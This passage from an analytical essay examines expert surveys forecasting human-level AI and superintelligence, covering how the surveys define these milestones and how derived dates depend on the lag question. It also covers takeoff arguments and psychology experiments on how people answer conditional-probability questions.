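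The other difference is that people asked about FAOL had to think about particular occupations first. They gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In 2023, the largest group of answers named jobs in computing and mathematics (91), and another 77 named work in the sciences. Many respondents had apparently just been thinking about how hard it would be to replace people like themselves.

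This explanation seems more convincing, though naming a final occupation is probably not the only cause. The combined forecasts for surgeons and for AI researchers were already later than the forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI could by definition do every task a surgeon or an AI researcher does. Picturing a person at work may be enough to make automation seem further off than it does when the question is about "tasks".

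If so, it may affect the lag answers too. In the 2022 questionnaire, the lag question came on the page after the questions about HLMI or occupations, with the task-based definition of HLMI printed above it. Only some respondents had therefore just been thinking about occupations such as surgeon and salesperson. Comparing the two groups' lag answers would show whether how people picture human-level AI changes how long after it they expect superintelligence.

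### When some abilities arrive long before others

The definitions matter more because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. ESPAI measures the lag from the point when machines outperform people at every task. Muehlhauser pointed out that by the time AI reaches human level in the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly superhuman in many or most of the others. The 2018 forecasts imply the same. If machines can do 90% of tasks after 25 years and 99% after 50, they have another 25 years to improve at the easier tasks before they can do most of the harder ones, which is as long as the whole lag in the illustration above.

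The lag can then shrink to almost nothing. Suppose software is far better than any plumber at diagnosing faults and planning repairs, but no robot has hands good enough to do the repairs. Then a company builds a cheap robot hand that can. Within months, machines go from being unable to replace plumbers to being vastly better than them. If plumbing was the last profession machines couldn't do, HLMI and superintelligence arrive almost together.

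If superintelligence has to cover only most professions, as in Müller and Bostrom's wording, it can arrive before ESPAI's HLMI, which is why one of Amir's lags is negative. ESPAI's own end point mostly rules this out, because machines can't be vastly better than people at all professions while people are still better at one. The exception would be a system that was vastly more capable than people at everything but also more expensive. It would count as superintelligence under ESPAI's wording but not yet as HLMI.

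The questionnaires offered no way to enter a negative lag. Someone who expected superintelligence to exist already when human-level AI arrived should have entered 100% for both periods. Few people can have expected this, since three quarters of respondents in 2016 gave a probability of 25% or less for the two-year period.

The lag also depends on which abilities machines acquire last. The argument for a short lag is that machines will speed up AI research. If AI research is one of the last kinds of work to be automated, this feedback will be only getting started when HLMI arrives, and most of its effects will fall within the lag. If AI research is automated early and the last obstacle is something like plumbing, the feedback may have been running for years before HLMI arrives and the lag begins. Respondents seem to have expected AI research to be automated late. In 2023, they gave AI researcher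 the latest date of the four occupations they were asked about.

### The case of mathematics

Mathematics shows how much the real order of events can differ from the expected one. In 2023, AI Impacts added a milestone in which an AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The combined forecast reached an even chance of this milestone later than an even chance of HLMI, which it put at 2047. This order is odd but not quite contradictory, because a machine might do every task better than human workers and still need some time to solve a problem that none of them had solved.

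In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system showed that a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The group of AI agents that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours.

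Whether this meets the milestone depends on how we interpret "without more input from humans". OpenAI began by trying its agents on all the open Millennium problems, which is close to handing them the list. But its staff then intervened. When some agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through, and used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.

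The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Earlier publications shouldn't count as "more input", since every human mathematician relies on them too. It is less clear whether the steering by OpenAI's staff should count. On a strict reading it does, and the milestone was narrowly missed. However, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could get AI to do it in less than a year, and much of the staff's work was passing the agents' own results around, which software could surely do as well. The milestone therefore seems to have become feasible in 2026 or very soon after, about two decades ahead of the forecast.

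The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous Millennium problem, is a weaker example because it took plenty of human input. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the company's model Claude through months of work. He released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt, according to a comparison relayed by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

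None of this would be enough to reach HLMI, the point from which ESPAI measures the lag to superintelligence. Machines would also have to be better and cheaper than electricians at tasks such as wiring a new house, another milestone added in 2023. The respondents' date for an even chance of that was earlier than their date for HLMI, while their date for an even chance of AI solving a great mathematical problem was later. So AI can already do something that no mathematician had managed in about 90 years, but reaching ESPAI's starting point still depends on machines doing manual work.

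A few spectacular proofs by AI show that respondents were badly wrong about which abilities would come late. Anyone who answered the lag question in 2023 by picturing the world on the day HLMI arrived may therefore have pictured it incorrectly. But mathematics is only one profession, and the proofs don't show that AI is better at everything mathematicians do, so they don't establish that the lag will be zero or negative.

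### Whether a rough threshold is good enough

Even so, the vagueness may do little harm. If AI improves quickly across the board, it will pass every version of human level within a short time. Muehlhauser expected AI to seem to "woosh" past most such milestones, unless the abilities that matter most for improving AI arrived last. If only a year separated Müller and Bostrom's HLMI from AI Impacts' version, it would hardly matter which one a respondent had in mind when estimating the probability of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI.

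The medians offer some support for a related defense, that a more careful definition might not have changed the answers much. Müller and Bostrom's respondents and AI Impacts' respondents gave the same median of 10% for two years, even though the surveys described both the starting point and the endpoint differently. The differences in wording may have canceled out, but it is at least as likely that most respondents read "human-level" and "far above human" into the question and paid little attention to the details. In that case, the vagueness lies in what they imagined.

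The lag question is meant to find out whether AI capabilities will rise quickly, so it shouldn't assume that they will. People who expect a quick rise can ignore the definitions, because they expect AI to reach all the thresholds at about the same time. But the thresholds may be decades apart for people who expect slow and uneven progress, as a large share of respondents seem to. In 2018, the median respondents put 40 years between AI doing half of all tasks and 99% of them.

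The vagueness of "human-level AI" affects the two-year answers most. If two respondents start counting five years apart, their two-year probabilities cover periods that don't overlap, while the thirty-year periods share 25 years.

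## Turning the answers into calendar dates

Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents to name a year for superintelligence, so anyone who quotes one from their survey has calculated it from the answers about HLMI and the lag. The calculation is simple, but it requires assumptions beyond those answers.

To find the probability of superintelligence by a given year, take each year in which HLMI could arrive. Multiply the probability that HLMI arrives in that year by the probability that superintelligence follows in the time left, then add up the results. If T is the given year, t a possible arrival year for HLMI and L the lag in years, then

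P(superintelligence by T) = Σ P(HLMI in t) × P(L ≤ T − t, given HLMI in t)

where the sum covers every t up to T. Suppose HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2045, and otherwise comes after 2050 or never. Superintelligence by 2050 then requires a lag of at most 20 years in one case and at most 5 in the other. If those lags have probabilities of 60% and 15%, the answer is 20% × 60% + 30% × 15%, or 16.5%.

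The formula assumes that superintelligence cannot come before HLMI. Whether that is true depends on how the two are defined, as Amir's forecasts showed, but it is a fair assumption when both definitions come from the same survey.

### The whole Müller–Bostrom sample

The median answers gave Müller and Bostrom's version of HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A rough calculation can treat HLMI as arriving in one of these three years and give each year the probability nearest to it. That gives 2022 the 10% before it and half of the 40% between 2022 and 2040, for a total of 30%. Likewise, 2040 gets 40% and 2075 gets 30%.

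The lag curve starts at 0% when HLMI arrives and passes through the two median answers, 10% at 2 years and 75% at 30. With straight lines between these points, the probability for a lag of between 2 and 30 years is

P(lag of at most L years) = 10% + 2.32% × (L − 2)

because the curve has to climb 65 percentage points in 28 years. After year 30 there is nothing to go on. The missing 25% could all follow immediately, or superintelligence might never come if it has not come by then. These two extremes give a range.

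| HLMI arrives in | Weight | Chance of superintelligence by 2059 | Weight × chance | Chance of superintelligence by 2067 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30% | 75–100% | 22.5–30.0% | 75–100% | 22.5–30.0% |
| 2040 | 40% | 49.5% | 19.8% | 68.0% | 27.2% |
| 2075 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 42.3–49.8% | | 49.7–57.2% |

The median date for superintelligence is therefore about 2059 if all the remaining probability falls right after year 30, and about 2067 if none of it does. If the lag curve keeps climbing at the same rate, the median is about 2061.

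Using only three arrival years has little effect on the result. Spreading the HLMI probability evenly over the years between them gives 2061 to 2069. Assuming a straight line in the lag curve matters much more. A curve that jumps to 75% just after year 2 puts the median at about 2042, and one that stays at 10% until year 30 puts it at 2070.

The calculation can also be done without a curve, but the result is much vaguer. The medians support a probability of between about 38% and 80% that superintelligence arrives by 2070, provided that the lag does not depend on when HLMI arrives. The minimum comes from the 50% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040. That would leave at least 30 years before 2070, so at least 75% of that 50% counts, which is 37.5%. At most, all of the 50% counts, along with 75% of the 40% chance that HLMI arrives between 2040 and 2075, which adds up to 80%.

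All these figures describe opinion in 2012 and 2013. The 30% on 2022 stands for every arrival up to about 2031, so it is too early to drop it completely. Dropping it because HLMI had not arrived by 2022 would also ignore how quickly AI has improved over the past decade.

### The most-cited authors and the other groups

The most-cited authors gave median years of 2024, 2050 and 2070 for HLMI, and median lag probabilities of 5% within two years and 50% within 30. Their lag curve, 5% + 1.61% × (L − 2) between years 2 and 30, is therefore lower and less steep. It also leaves out twice as much of the probability, because half lies beyond year 30.

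| HLMI arrives in | Weight | Chance of superintelligence by 2075 | Weight × chance | Chance of superintelligence by 2100 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30% | 50–100% | 15.0–30.0% | 50–100% | 15.0–30.0% |
| 2050 | 40% | 42.0% | 16.8% | 50–100% | 20.0–40.0% |
| 2070 | 30% | 9.8% | 2.9% | 50% | 15.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 34.7–49.7% | | 50.0–85.0% |

The median date ranges from about 2075 to about 2100. The later date is sensitive to small changes in the answers. If superintelligence never arrives more than 30 years after human-level AI, its cumulative probability reaches exactly 50% in 2100 and rises no further. There would be no median date if the median answer to the lag question had been 49%.

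Müller and Bostrom's paper is the better source of HLMI dates for anyone repeating this calculation. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary page based on Bostrom's book, lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors. Those years would give a range of 2070 to 2105.

The other groups can go through the same calculation.

| Group | Median HLMI years (10%, 50%, 90%) | Lag answers (2 and 30 years) | Derived median for superintelligence |
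|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 15%, 90% | 2055–2058 |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 10%, 60% | 2072–2091 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 5%, 50% | 2075–2100 |
| Greek AI association | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 5%, 55% | 2077–2114 |
| All respondents | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 10%, 75% | 2059–2067 |

Except for the AGI conference-goers, every group has a range that begins after the range for all respondents ends. The conference-goers were the largest group, and they expected HLMI early and superintelligence soon after. A date of around 2060 is therefore close to what their answers imply, but at least a decade earlier than the date implied by any other group's answers.

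ESPAI gives a much wider range. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, lists 2031, 2047 and 2110 as the years by which the combined forecast for ESPAI's HLMI reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. Under the same nearest-date rule, these years get weights of 35%, 30% and 35%. With lag answers of 10% and 60%, the median for superintelligence falls anywhere from 2071 to 2124. The range is so wide because the 80% date is so late. If superintelligence never arrives more than 30 years after HLMI, the 2031 and 2047 dates together contribute at most 39%, and the total doesn't reach 50% until well after 2110.

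### Shortcuts and their errors

The best-known derived date is probably 2060, which the blogger Tim Urban proposed in the second part of an essay on AI for Wait But Why (2015). Urban noted that the survey doesn't show what lag the median participant would have thought 50% likely, so he guessed 20 years from the two probabilities. He added this to 2040, the median year for HLMI, and called the result the median opinion of the world's AI experts.

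The guess of 20 years was good, since the straight line gives 19. But medians do not generally add up. Suppose HLMI takes 10 years with a probability of 60% and 100 years otherwise, while the lag is 5 years with a probability of 60% and 50 years otherwise. Adding the medians of 10 and 5 puts superintelligence 15 years away, but the probability that both periods are short is only 36%. The true median is 60 years, because the next-quickest combination is 10 years to HLMI followed by a 50-year lag.

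Urban's answer is still within the range of 2059 to 2067, near the early end. Suppose all the remaining probability falls just after year 30. By 2059, human-level AI that arrived in 2022 would certainly have led to superintelligence, and an arrival in 2075 would not yet have happened. The total probability of superintelligence therefore reaches 50% when half of the 2040 arrivals have led to it, at the median date plus the median lag. So the shortcut of adding the medians works here if no lag is much longer than 30 years. For the most-cited authors it would give 2050 + 30 = 2080, again nearer the early end of their range.

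The Wait But Why essay is weaker when it claims that a large portion of the people who know most about the topic would agree that 2060 is "a very reasonable estimate". Nobody had asked them this, and the most-cited authors' own answers imply a date at least 15 years later.

A table in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a different shortcut. It gives probabilities for superintelligence of "10% by 2042" and "75% by 2070", which are the survey's lag answers counted from 2040. This treats HLMI as certain to arrive in 2040, although the respondents thought it only 50% likely by then.

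The error makes the early probability too low and the late one too high. HLMI arriving in 2022 would leave 20 years for superintelligence to follow by 2042, so the formula gives about 20% for that date, twice McAleese's figure. HLMI may still not have arrived by 2070, so the formula gives 53% to 60% for that date instead of 75%. The paper's argument depends mostly on superintelligence being likely this century, and the error matters little for that claim because the formula gives 72% to 89% by 2100 for the whole sample. For the most-cited authors, however, it gives only 50% to 85%.

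In the worked example, adding 30 years to the 90% date for HLMI gives 2105, and the chance of superintelligence by then is between 75% and 93%, depending on what happens after year 30. The date is therefore less cautious than it may look. The 30-year lag had a probability of 75% and the HLMI date had a probability of 90%, so neither figure can be used as the probability for 2105.

Readers may also take "within 30 years" as the expected lag and arrive at 2070. Müller and Bostrom make this mistake easier by writing in their conclusion that AI will move on to superintelligence in "2 years (10%) to 30 years (75%)" after reaching human ability, which sounds like a low and a high estimate. The median respondent thought superintelligence would probably arrive within 30 years, but the mean lag also depends on how long it takes in the remaining quarter of cases. On the straight-line curve, the mean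 is 18 years if those cases all come just after year 30, and 43 years if they take another century on average.

### What the survey did not ask

A few more questions would have prevented most of these problems. Asking about one more period in the lag question, such as 100 years, would have narrowed the ranges considerably. It would have helped most with the most-cited authors, whose 25-year range comes entirely from the half of the probability that lies beyond year 30.

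The lag question also did not offer "never" as an answer. A respondent who thought superintelligence impossible would presumably have entered 0% twice. Someone who expected it 80 years after HLMI would have entered much the same, though the two views imply very different dates.

The HLMI question did have a "never" box, but Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. If they were also left out of the medians, the median 90% date of 2075 is the middle answer of about 142 people. Counting "never" as later than any year would move that median to the answer about 60% of the way from the earliest to the latest of those 142. Working out how much later that is would require the raw answers.

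A later 90% date for HLMI would not in itself change the median for superintelligence in the whole sample. Both 2059 and 2067 come before 2075, so arrivals in 2075 contribute nothing to either. For the same reason, an objection by Bostrom matters less here. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to another part of his book, quotes him as saying that the survey's medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". He thought a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was too low. If he is right, the change would mostly affect the later part of the curve. For instance, the year by which superintelligence is 75% likely, which is 2080 at the earliest, would move later along with the 90% date for HLMI.

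Allowing for a real chance that HLMI never comes has a larger effect, because it reduces the weight on every arrival year. If "never" gets 10% and the other weights shrink in proportion, the median for the whole sample moves from 2059–2067 to 2065–2077. For the most-cited authors, the early end of the range moves from 2075 to 2080, and the range no longer has a late end because the cumulative probability never reaches 50%.

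War or a lasting ban on AI research could have much the same effect. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume, when dating HLMI, that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but they did not repeat this for the lag. So the HLMI dates leave out the risk of disruption, while the lag answers may or may not include it. A respondent who thought that governments would halt AI development as soon as HLMI appeared could reasonably have lowered her lag probability, unless she carried the assumption over from the previous question. The derived dates mix lag answers given with and without the assumption, and they are conditional on nothing seriously interrupting research before HLMI arrives.

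### Combining people before or after combining answers

Each respondent had views about when HLMI would come and what would follow. Taking the medians of the dates and the lags separately ignores which date went with which lag. Suppose three respondents, each certain of their forecasts, expect HLMI in 2030, 2050 and 2080, and expect lags of 2, 20 and 50 years, not necessarily in that order. The median year for HLMI is 2050 and the median lag is 20 years however the dates and lags are paired, but the dates for superintelligence depend on the pairing.

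| HLMI forecast | Superintelligence in group A | Superintelligence in group B | Superintelligence in group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2032 (lag of 2) | 2050 (lag of 20) | 2032 (lag of 2) |
| 2050 | 2070 (lag of 20) | 2052 (lag of 2) | 2100 (lag of 50) |
| 2080 | 2130 (lag of 50) | 2130 (lag of 50) | 2100 (lag of 20) |
| Median date | 2070 | 2052 | 2100 |

All three groups would look identical in a published table of medians, and adding the medians would give 2070 for each. That date is right for group A, 18 years too late for group B and 30 years too early for group C.

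The better method is to apply the formula to each respondent's own answers, which gives one superintelligence curve per person, and then combine the curves. An analyst would still have to guess what each person thought about lags of more than 30 years, but each person's dates for human-level AI would stay paired with their own answers about the lag. This should be feasible for the first survey, since Müller and Bostrom say they put the anonymized raw data online. With ESPAI it would work only for respondents who answered both the HLMI question and the lag question, because AI Impacts asked others about FAOL instead.

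We can make a rough version of this calculation from the published group results. Calculating a curve for each of the four groups and averaging the curves, weighted by the number of responses, puts the median at 2065 to 2072, five or six years later than the 2059 to 2067 from the pooled medians. Some of the difference comes from using averages instead of medians, but keeping each group's late HLMI dates together with its low lag answers also contributes. The groups most resemble group A in the example, where early dates go with short lags, although individuals within a group may not follow this pattern.

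Adamczewski describes two basic ways to combine the curves: fix a year and combine people's probabilities, or fix a probability and combine people's years. Averaging the years doesn't work. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years.

The ESPAI papers average the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because it gives the same curve in both directions, but has very low confidence that this is an improvement. The choice changes the numbers a lot. The median curve starts lower and ends higher than the average curve, so it makes experts look more certain about the date than they are as a group.

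Neither curve necessarily matches anyone's opinion. For FAOL, Adamczewski found that answers for both 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% or near 100%, with few in between. The 30-year lag answers in the Müller–Bostrom survey were also widely spread. A derived date such as 2060 may therefore be one that few people expect, because some expect superintelligence much sooner and others expect it much later or not at all.

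### Whether an early arrival makes the lag longer or shorter

The calculations so far used the same lag curve for every arrival year. The survey gives no reason to think this is correct. The lag question doesn't specify when HLMI arrives, so a careful respondent would have to average over early and late arrivals, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and saw a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of an early arrival and a 60% chance within 30 years of a late one, should enter 75%, which is too low for the early case and too high for the late one.

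An early arrival is some reason to expect a shorter lag, because both depend on how hard it is to build capable AI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson concludes that takeoff will be faster if human-level AI turns out to be easy to develop. His takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, so it ends at roughly human level, where the lag begins.

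Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy gives two mechanisms. Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If human-level AI needs only a little more effective compute than existing systems, the gap cannot be that large. Human-level AI would also arrive while the biggest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so companies could cross much of the gap quickly by taking a larger share.

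*AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also links early arrival with fast progress afterwards. Feedback in AI research was at least as strong as in the group's earlier, more aggressive model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group built in some of the correlation by assuming that AIs which improve quickly at coding also improve quickly at choosing research directions.

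The main argument for the opposite view is that chips accumulate over time, so the "compute overhang" should be small if human-level AI comes early and large if it comes late. A compute overhang is a stock of chips much larger than the first human-level system needs. Developers could use a large one to run huge numbers of copies or train a much larger successor immediately. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman uses this argument to defend OpenAI's preference for an early start, writing that short timelines seem more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

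*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case in more detail, though its two authors do not fully accept it. They add that an agreement to slow down would be easier to reach while there are few leading companies, all Western and most willing to admit the risks. But they note that competition could intensify, and one reader objected that the speed of takeoff is mostly determined by the technology rather than chosen by companies. The coordination argument is also more fragile than the one about chips, since it depends on who is ahead when human-level AI arrives.

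Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers at the AI Futures Project, doubts the direction of the correlation in the group's own simulation. He suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, because a vast amount of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

Davidson's work shows how both arguments can be right. If the difficulty of human-level AI is held fixed, a slower takeoff goes with an earlier arrival, because weaker but useful AI appears sooner and speeds up the remaining research. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. But survey respondents did not know how difficult human-level AI was. For them, an early arrival would have been evidence that it was easier than they had expected, which would suggest a shorter lag.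 Hardware would favor a longer lag, and more strongly the further apart the two arrival dates are.

A small change to the worked example shows how much the choice of 30-year probabilities matters. In each row below, these probabilities average 75% under the weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, so all three rows fit the median answer equally well. The 2-year probability stays at 10%.

| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years if HLMI arrives in 2022, 2040 or 2075 | Chance of superintelligence by 2040 | Median date if everything left follows right after year 30 | Median date if nothing follows after year 30 |
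|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% (no dependence) | 14% | 2059 | 2067 |
| 95%, 75%, 55% (early arrival, shorter lag) | 18% | 2059 | 2061 |
| 55%, 75%, 95% (early arrival, longer lag) | 11% | 2059 | 2078 |

If the lag is shorter after early arrivals, the late end of the range moves about six years earlier, and if it is longer, about ten years later. The early end doesn't move, because in that column every arrival in 2022 has led to superintelligence by 2059 anyway. Both changes are smaller than the one from switching between the AGI conference-goers' answers and the most-cited authors', even though these are fairly strong forms of dependence.

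Dependence would matter even less if the lag were very short. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower, because human-level AI could multiply the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold. The two dates would then be nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions against inferring such a short lag solely from an early date for human-level AI, which could still take years to become substantially superhuman.

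Müller and Bostrom could have measured directly how answers to the lag question depend on when HLMI arrives by asking the question twice, once assuming HLMI arrives in 2030 and once assuming it arrives in 2070.

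## Experiments on how people answer "assume that" questions

The formula for turning survey answers into dates treats each lag answer as a conditional probability, which is what the question asks for. But respondents may have answered a different question. In the earlier example where the correct answer was 75%, a respondent might enter 30%, the probability that HLMI will exist and that superintelligence will follow within 30 years. Psychologists have studied this mistake, called the conjunctive reading, mainly with statements of the form "if p then q", using cards, dice and colored chips.

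### Cards, dice and the probability of both events

Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told people how often each kind of case occurred and asked how likely an "if p then q" statement was to be true. *The probability of conditionals* (López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird, 2021), a review of such experiments, describes one of the packs of cards: 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. The statement was that if the card is yellow, it has a circle on it. One of the five yellow cards has a circle, so the conditional probability is 20%. The probability of drawing a yellow circle from the whole pack is 1 in 37, or about 3%. Half of the participants based their answers on the conditional probability, and most of the others used the probability that p and q were both true.

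López-Astorga and colleagues think people give the conjunctive answer because they first imagine the case where both parts of the conditional are true, here a yellow circle, and compare it with the whole pack. To get the conditional probability, they also have to set aside every card that isn't yellow.

Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of “If”*, gave a similar task to 61 high school students and then to 2,255 people online. In one of the four versions, an imaginary pack of 2,000 cards had 900 red As, 100 blue As, 500 red Bs and 500 blue Bs. Participants judged how likely it was that "If a card has an A, then it is red" would be true of ten cards drawn at random. They also judged how likely a card with an A was to be red (correct answer 90%) and how likely a card drawn from the whole pack was to be a red A (correct answer 45%). Online, 52% gave the "if" statement the same number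 as the first of these two questions, and only 10% gave it the same number as the second.

More than a third of participants gave some other number, but they weren't necessarily confused. Taken literally, the statement is false if even one of the ten cards is a blue A. Each card has a 95% chance of not being a blue A, so the chance that none of the ten is a blue A is about 60%, and a careful participant could have given that answer.

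The direct question is closer in form to the lag question, and people answered it fairly well. Their answers depended mostly on the proportion of As that were red, as they should. But they also gave slightly higher answers when red As made up more of the whole pack, which should have made no difference.

A 2004 experiment by Girotto and Johnson-Laird, also covered in the review, suggests that wording matters. In it, Paolo draws two of three cards, numbered 3, 6 and 8, and Vittorio says that if Paolo has the 8, he has the 3. Two of the three possible pairs include the 8, and one of those includes the 3, so the conditional probability is 1/2. The probability of his having both cards is 1/3. When asked how likely Vittorio's statement was to be true, 50% of participants gave the probability of his having both cards and 42% gave the conditional probability.

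Girotto and Johnson-Laird brought in Vittorio because, when they asked for the probability that "if Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3", people thinking aloud immediately rearranged the question. They supposed that Paolo had the 8, then asked themselves how likely he was to have the 3. The lag question already puts its assumption first, so it should produce fewer conjunctive answers than a question about whether a statement is true.

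Practice also helps. In an experiment by Fugard and colleagues (2011), participants judged statements about throws of a die. At the start, about 40% of their answers matched the conditional probability, and most of the others were conjunctive. By the end of 71 trials, about 80% matched. Participants gave conjunctive answers faster, which fits the idea that people who answer this way leave out a step. Survey respondents who see the lag question only once don't get this practice.

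In *Understanding Conditionals in the East* (2018), Nakamura, Shao and colleagues repeated a French experiment with 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students. Participants saw four square chips, three of them black, and three round ones. Some judged how likely it was that "If the chip is square, then it is black" was true, while others judged how likely someone was to win a bet on it. The conditional probability that a chip is black given that it is square is 3/4, and the probability that it is both square and black is 3/7.

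| Answer | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement true: 3/4 | 69% | 51% | 62% |
| Statement true: 3/7 | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| Bet won: 3/4 | 61% | 37% | 36% |
| Bet won: 3/7 | 18% | 34% | 48% |

Some of the Chinese and Japanese students who answered 3/7 wrote down their reasoning. They worked out the correct conditional probability, 3/4, and then multiplied it by 4/7, the chance of drawing a square chip. A person who doubts that HLMI will ever exist could make the same mistake by correctly estimating the chance of superintelligence given HLMI and then lowering it to allow for her doubts.

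People may let some cases lower a probability even when they understand that an assumption sets those cases aside. When Nakamura and colleagues offered "neither true nor false" as an option, 63% of the Chinese students and 54% of the Japanese students chose it for both kinds of round chip. Yet a fair number of students in the same experiment let the round chips lower the probability.

The mistake seems to be less common with statements about real events. In *The probability of causal conditionals* (2007), Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues used statements such as the claim that sales of Adidas's new football boots will increase if more superstars wear them. People's judgments followed the conditional probability, with no reliable sign of a separate group giving conjunctive answers. Nakamura and colleagues write that conjunctive answers do not occur at all with everyday conditionals.

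López-Astorga and colleagues disagree. They reanalyzed a 2014 study by Singmann and colleagues that used statements such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". On average, participants' answers were closer to the conditional probability in 1.9 of three trials and closer to the probability of both events in the other 1.1. This is a loose test, because even a random answer would be closer to one of the two. People probably do sometimes read such statements as claims that both events will happen, but not often.

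How much it matters depends on how likely the first event is:

conjunctive answer = conditional probability × probability of the first event

Only 5 of the 37 cards in Evans and colleagues' pack were yellow, so the conjunctive answer was less than a seventh of the correct one. The conjunctive reading makes a much smaller difference if a respondent thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of ever existing, lowering a lag answer of 75% to 67.5%.

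### Supposing that something is true and learning that it is

A respondent can understand the question and still fail to imagine how much the assumption should change her other beliefs. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested for this by comparing people who supposed that something was true with people who learned that it was. According to standard probability theory, someone who learns a fact and nothing else should give an event the same probability she previously gave it when assuming the fact was true.

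In the most relevant of the three experiments, 60 Princeton undergraduates judged how Bill Clinton had done in various swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Twenty saw on an election website that Clinton had won or lost one state, and then gave the probability that he had the same result in another. Another twenty supposed the first state's result without seeing it, and then made the same judgment. The last twenty judged the second state without any information about the first.

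| Group | Average probability | Average penalty for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Not told of a first result | 51% | 0.29 |

Learning the first result moved the average answer 13 points from that of the group with no information. Supposing the result moved it only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and the students who only supposed the result did no better.

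Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to simulate what it would be like to believe the assumption. They give the example of discovering lions roaming your neighborhood, where it is hard to say in advance how your other expectations would change.

The other two experiments, with 40 students each, used packs of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Students saw the pack briefly and then estimated, for instance, the chance that a card was green given that it showed a dog. In one experiment, students who saw the dog missed the correct proportion by 9 percentage points on average, and those who supposed it missed by 16. In the other, the errors were 13 and 21 points. But the average estimates were almost the same, at about 50%, whether students saw the dog or supposed it.

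The card results make it harder to attribute the whole effect to a lack of imagination, because seeing a dog on a card hardly changes a person's view of the world. Supposing may hold people's attention less well. The card results also suggest that supposing does not lower every probability. It should lower the answer when the assumed event makes the other event more likely, as a win in one state made a win in another more likely. The lag question fits this case because the existence of HLMI makes superintelligence more likely.

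The 11-point difference in the election experiment can't be used to correct other surveys. Each group had only 20 students, and nobody gave both kinds of answer. The students in the learning group also saw five real results during the session, which may have given them a better idea of how Clinton did overall. Students could not get that information by supposing a result.

### Checking whether the answers add up

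Survey researchers can test conditional answers by also asking for unconditional ones. If A is the event that respondents are asked to assume and C is the outcome, the answers should satisfy

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

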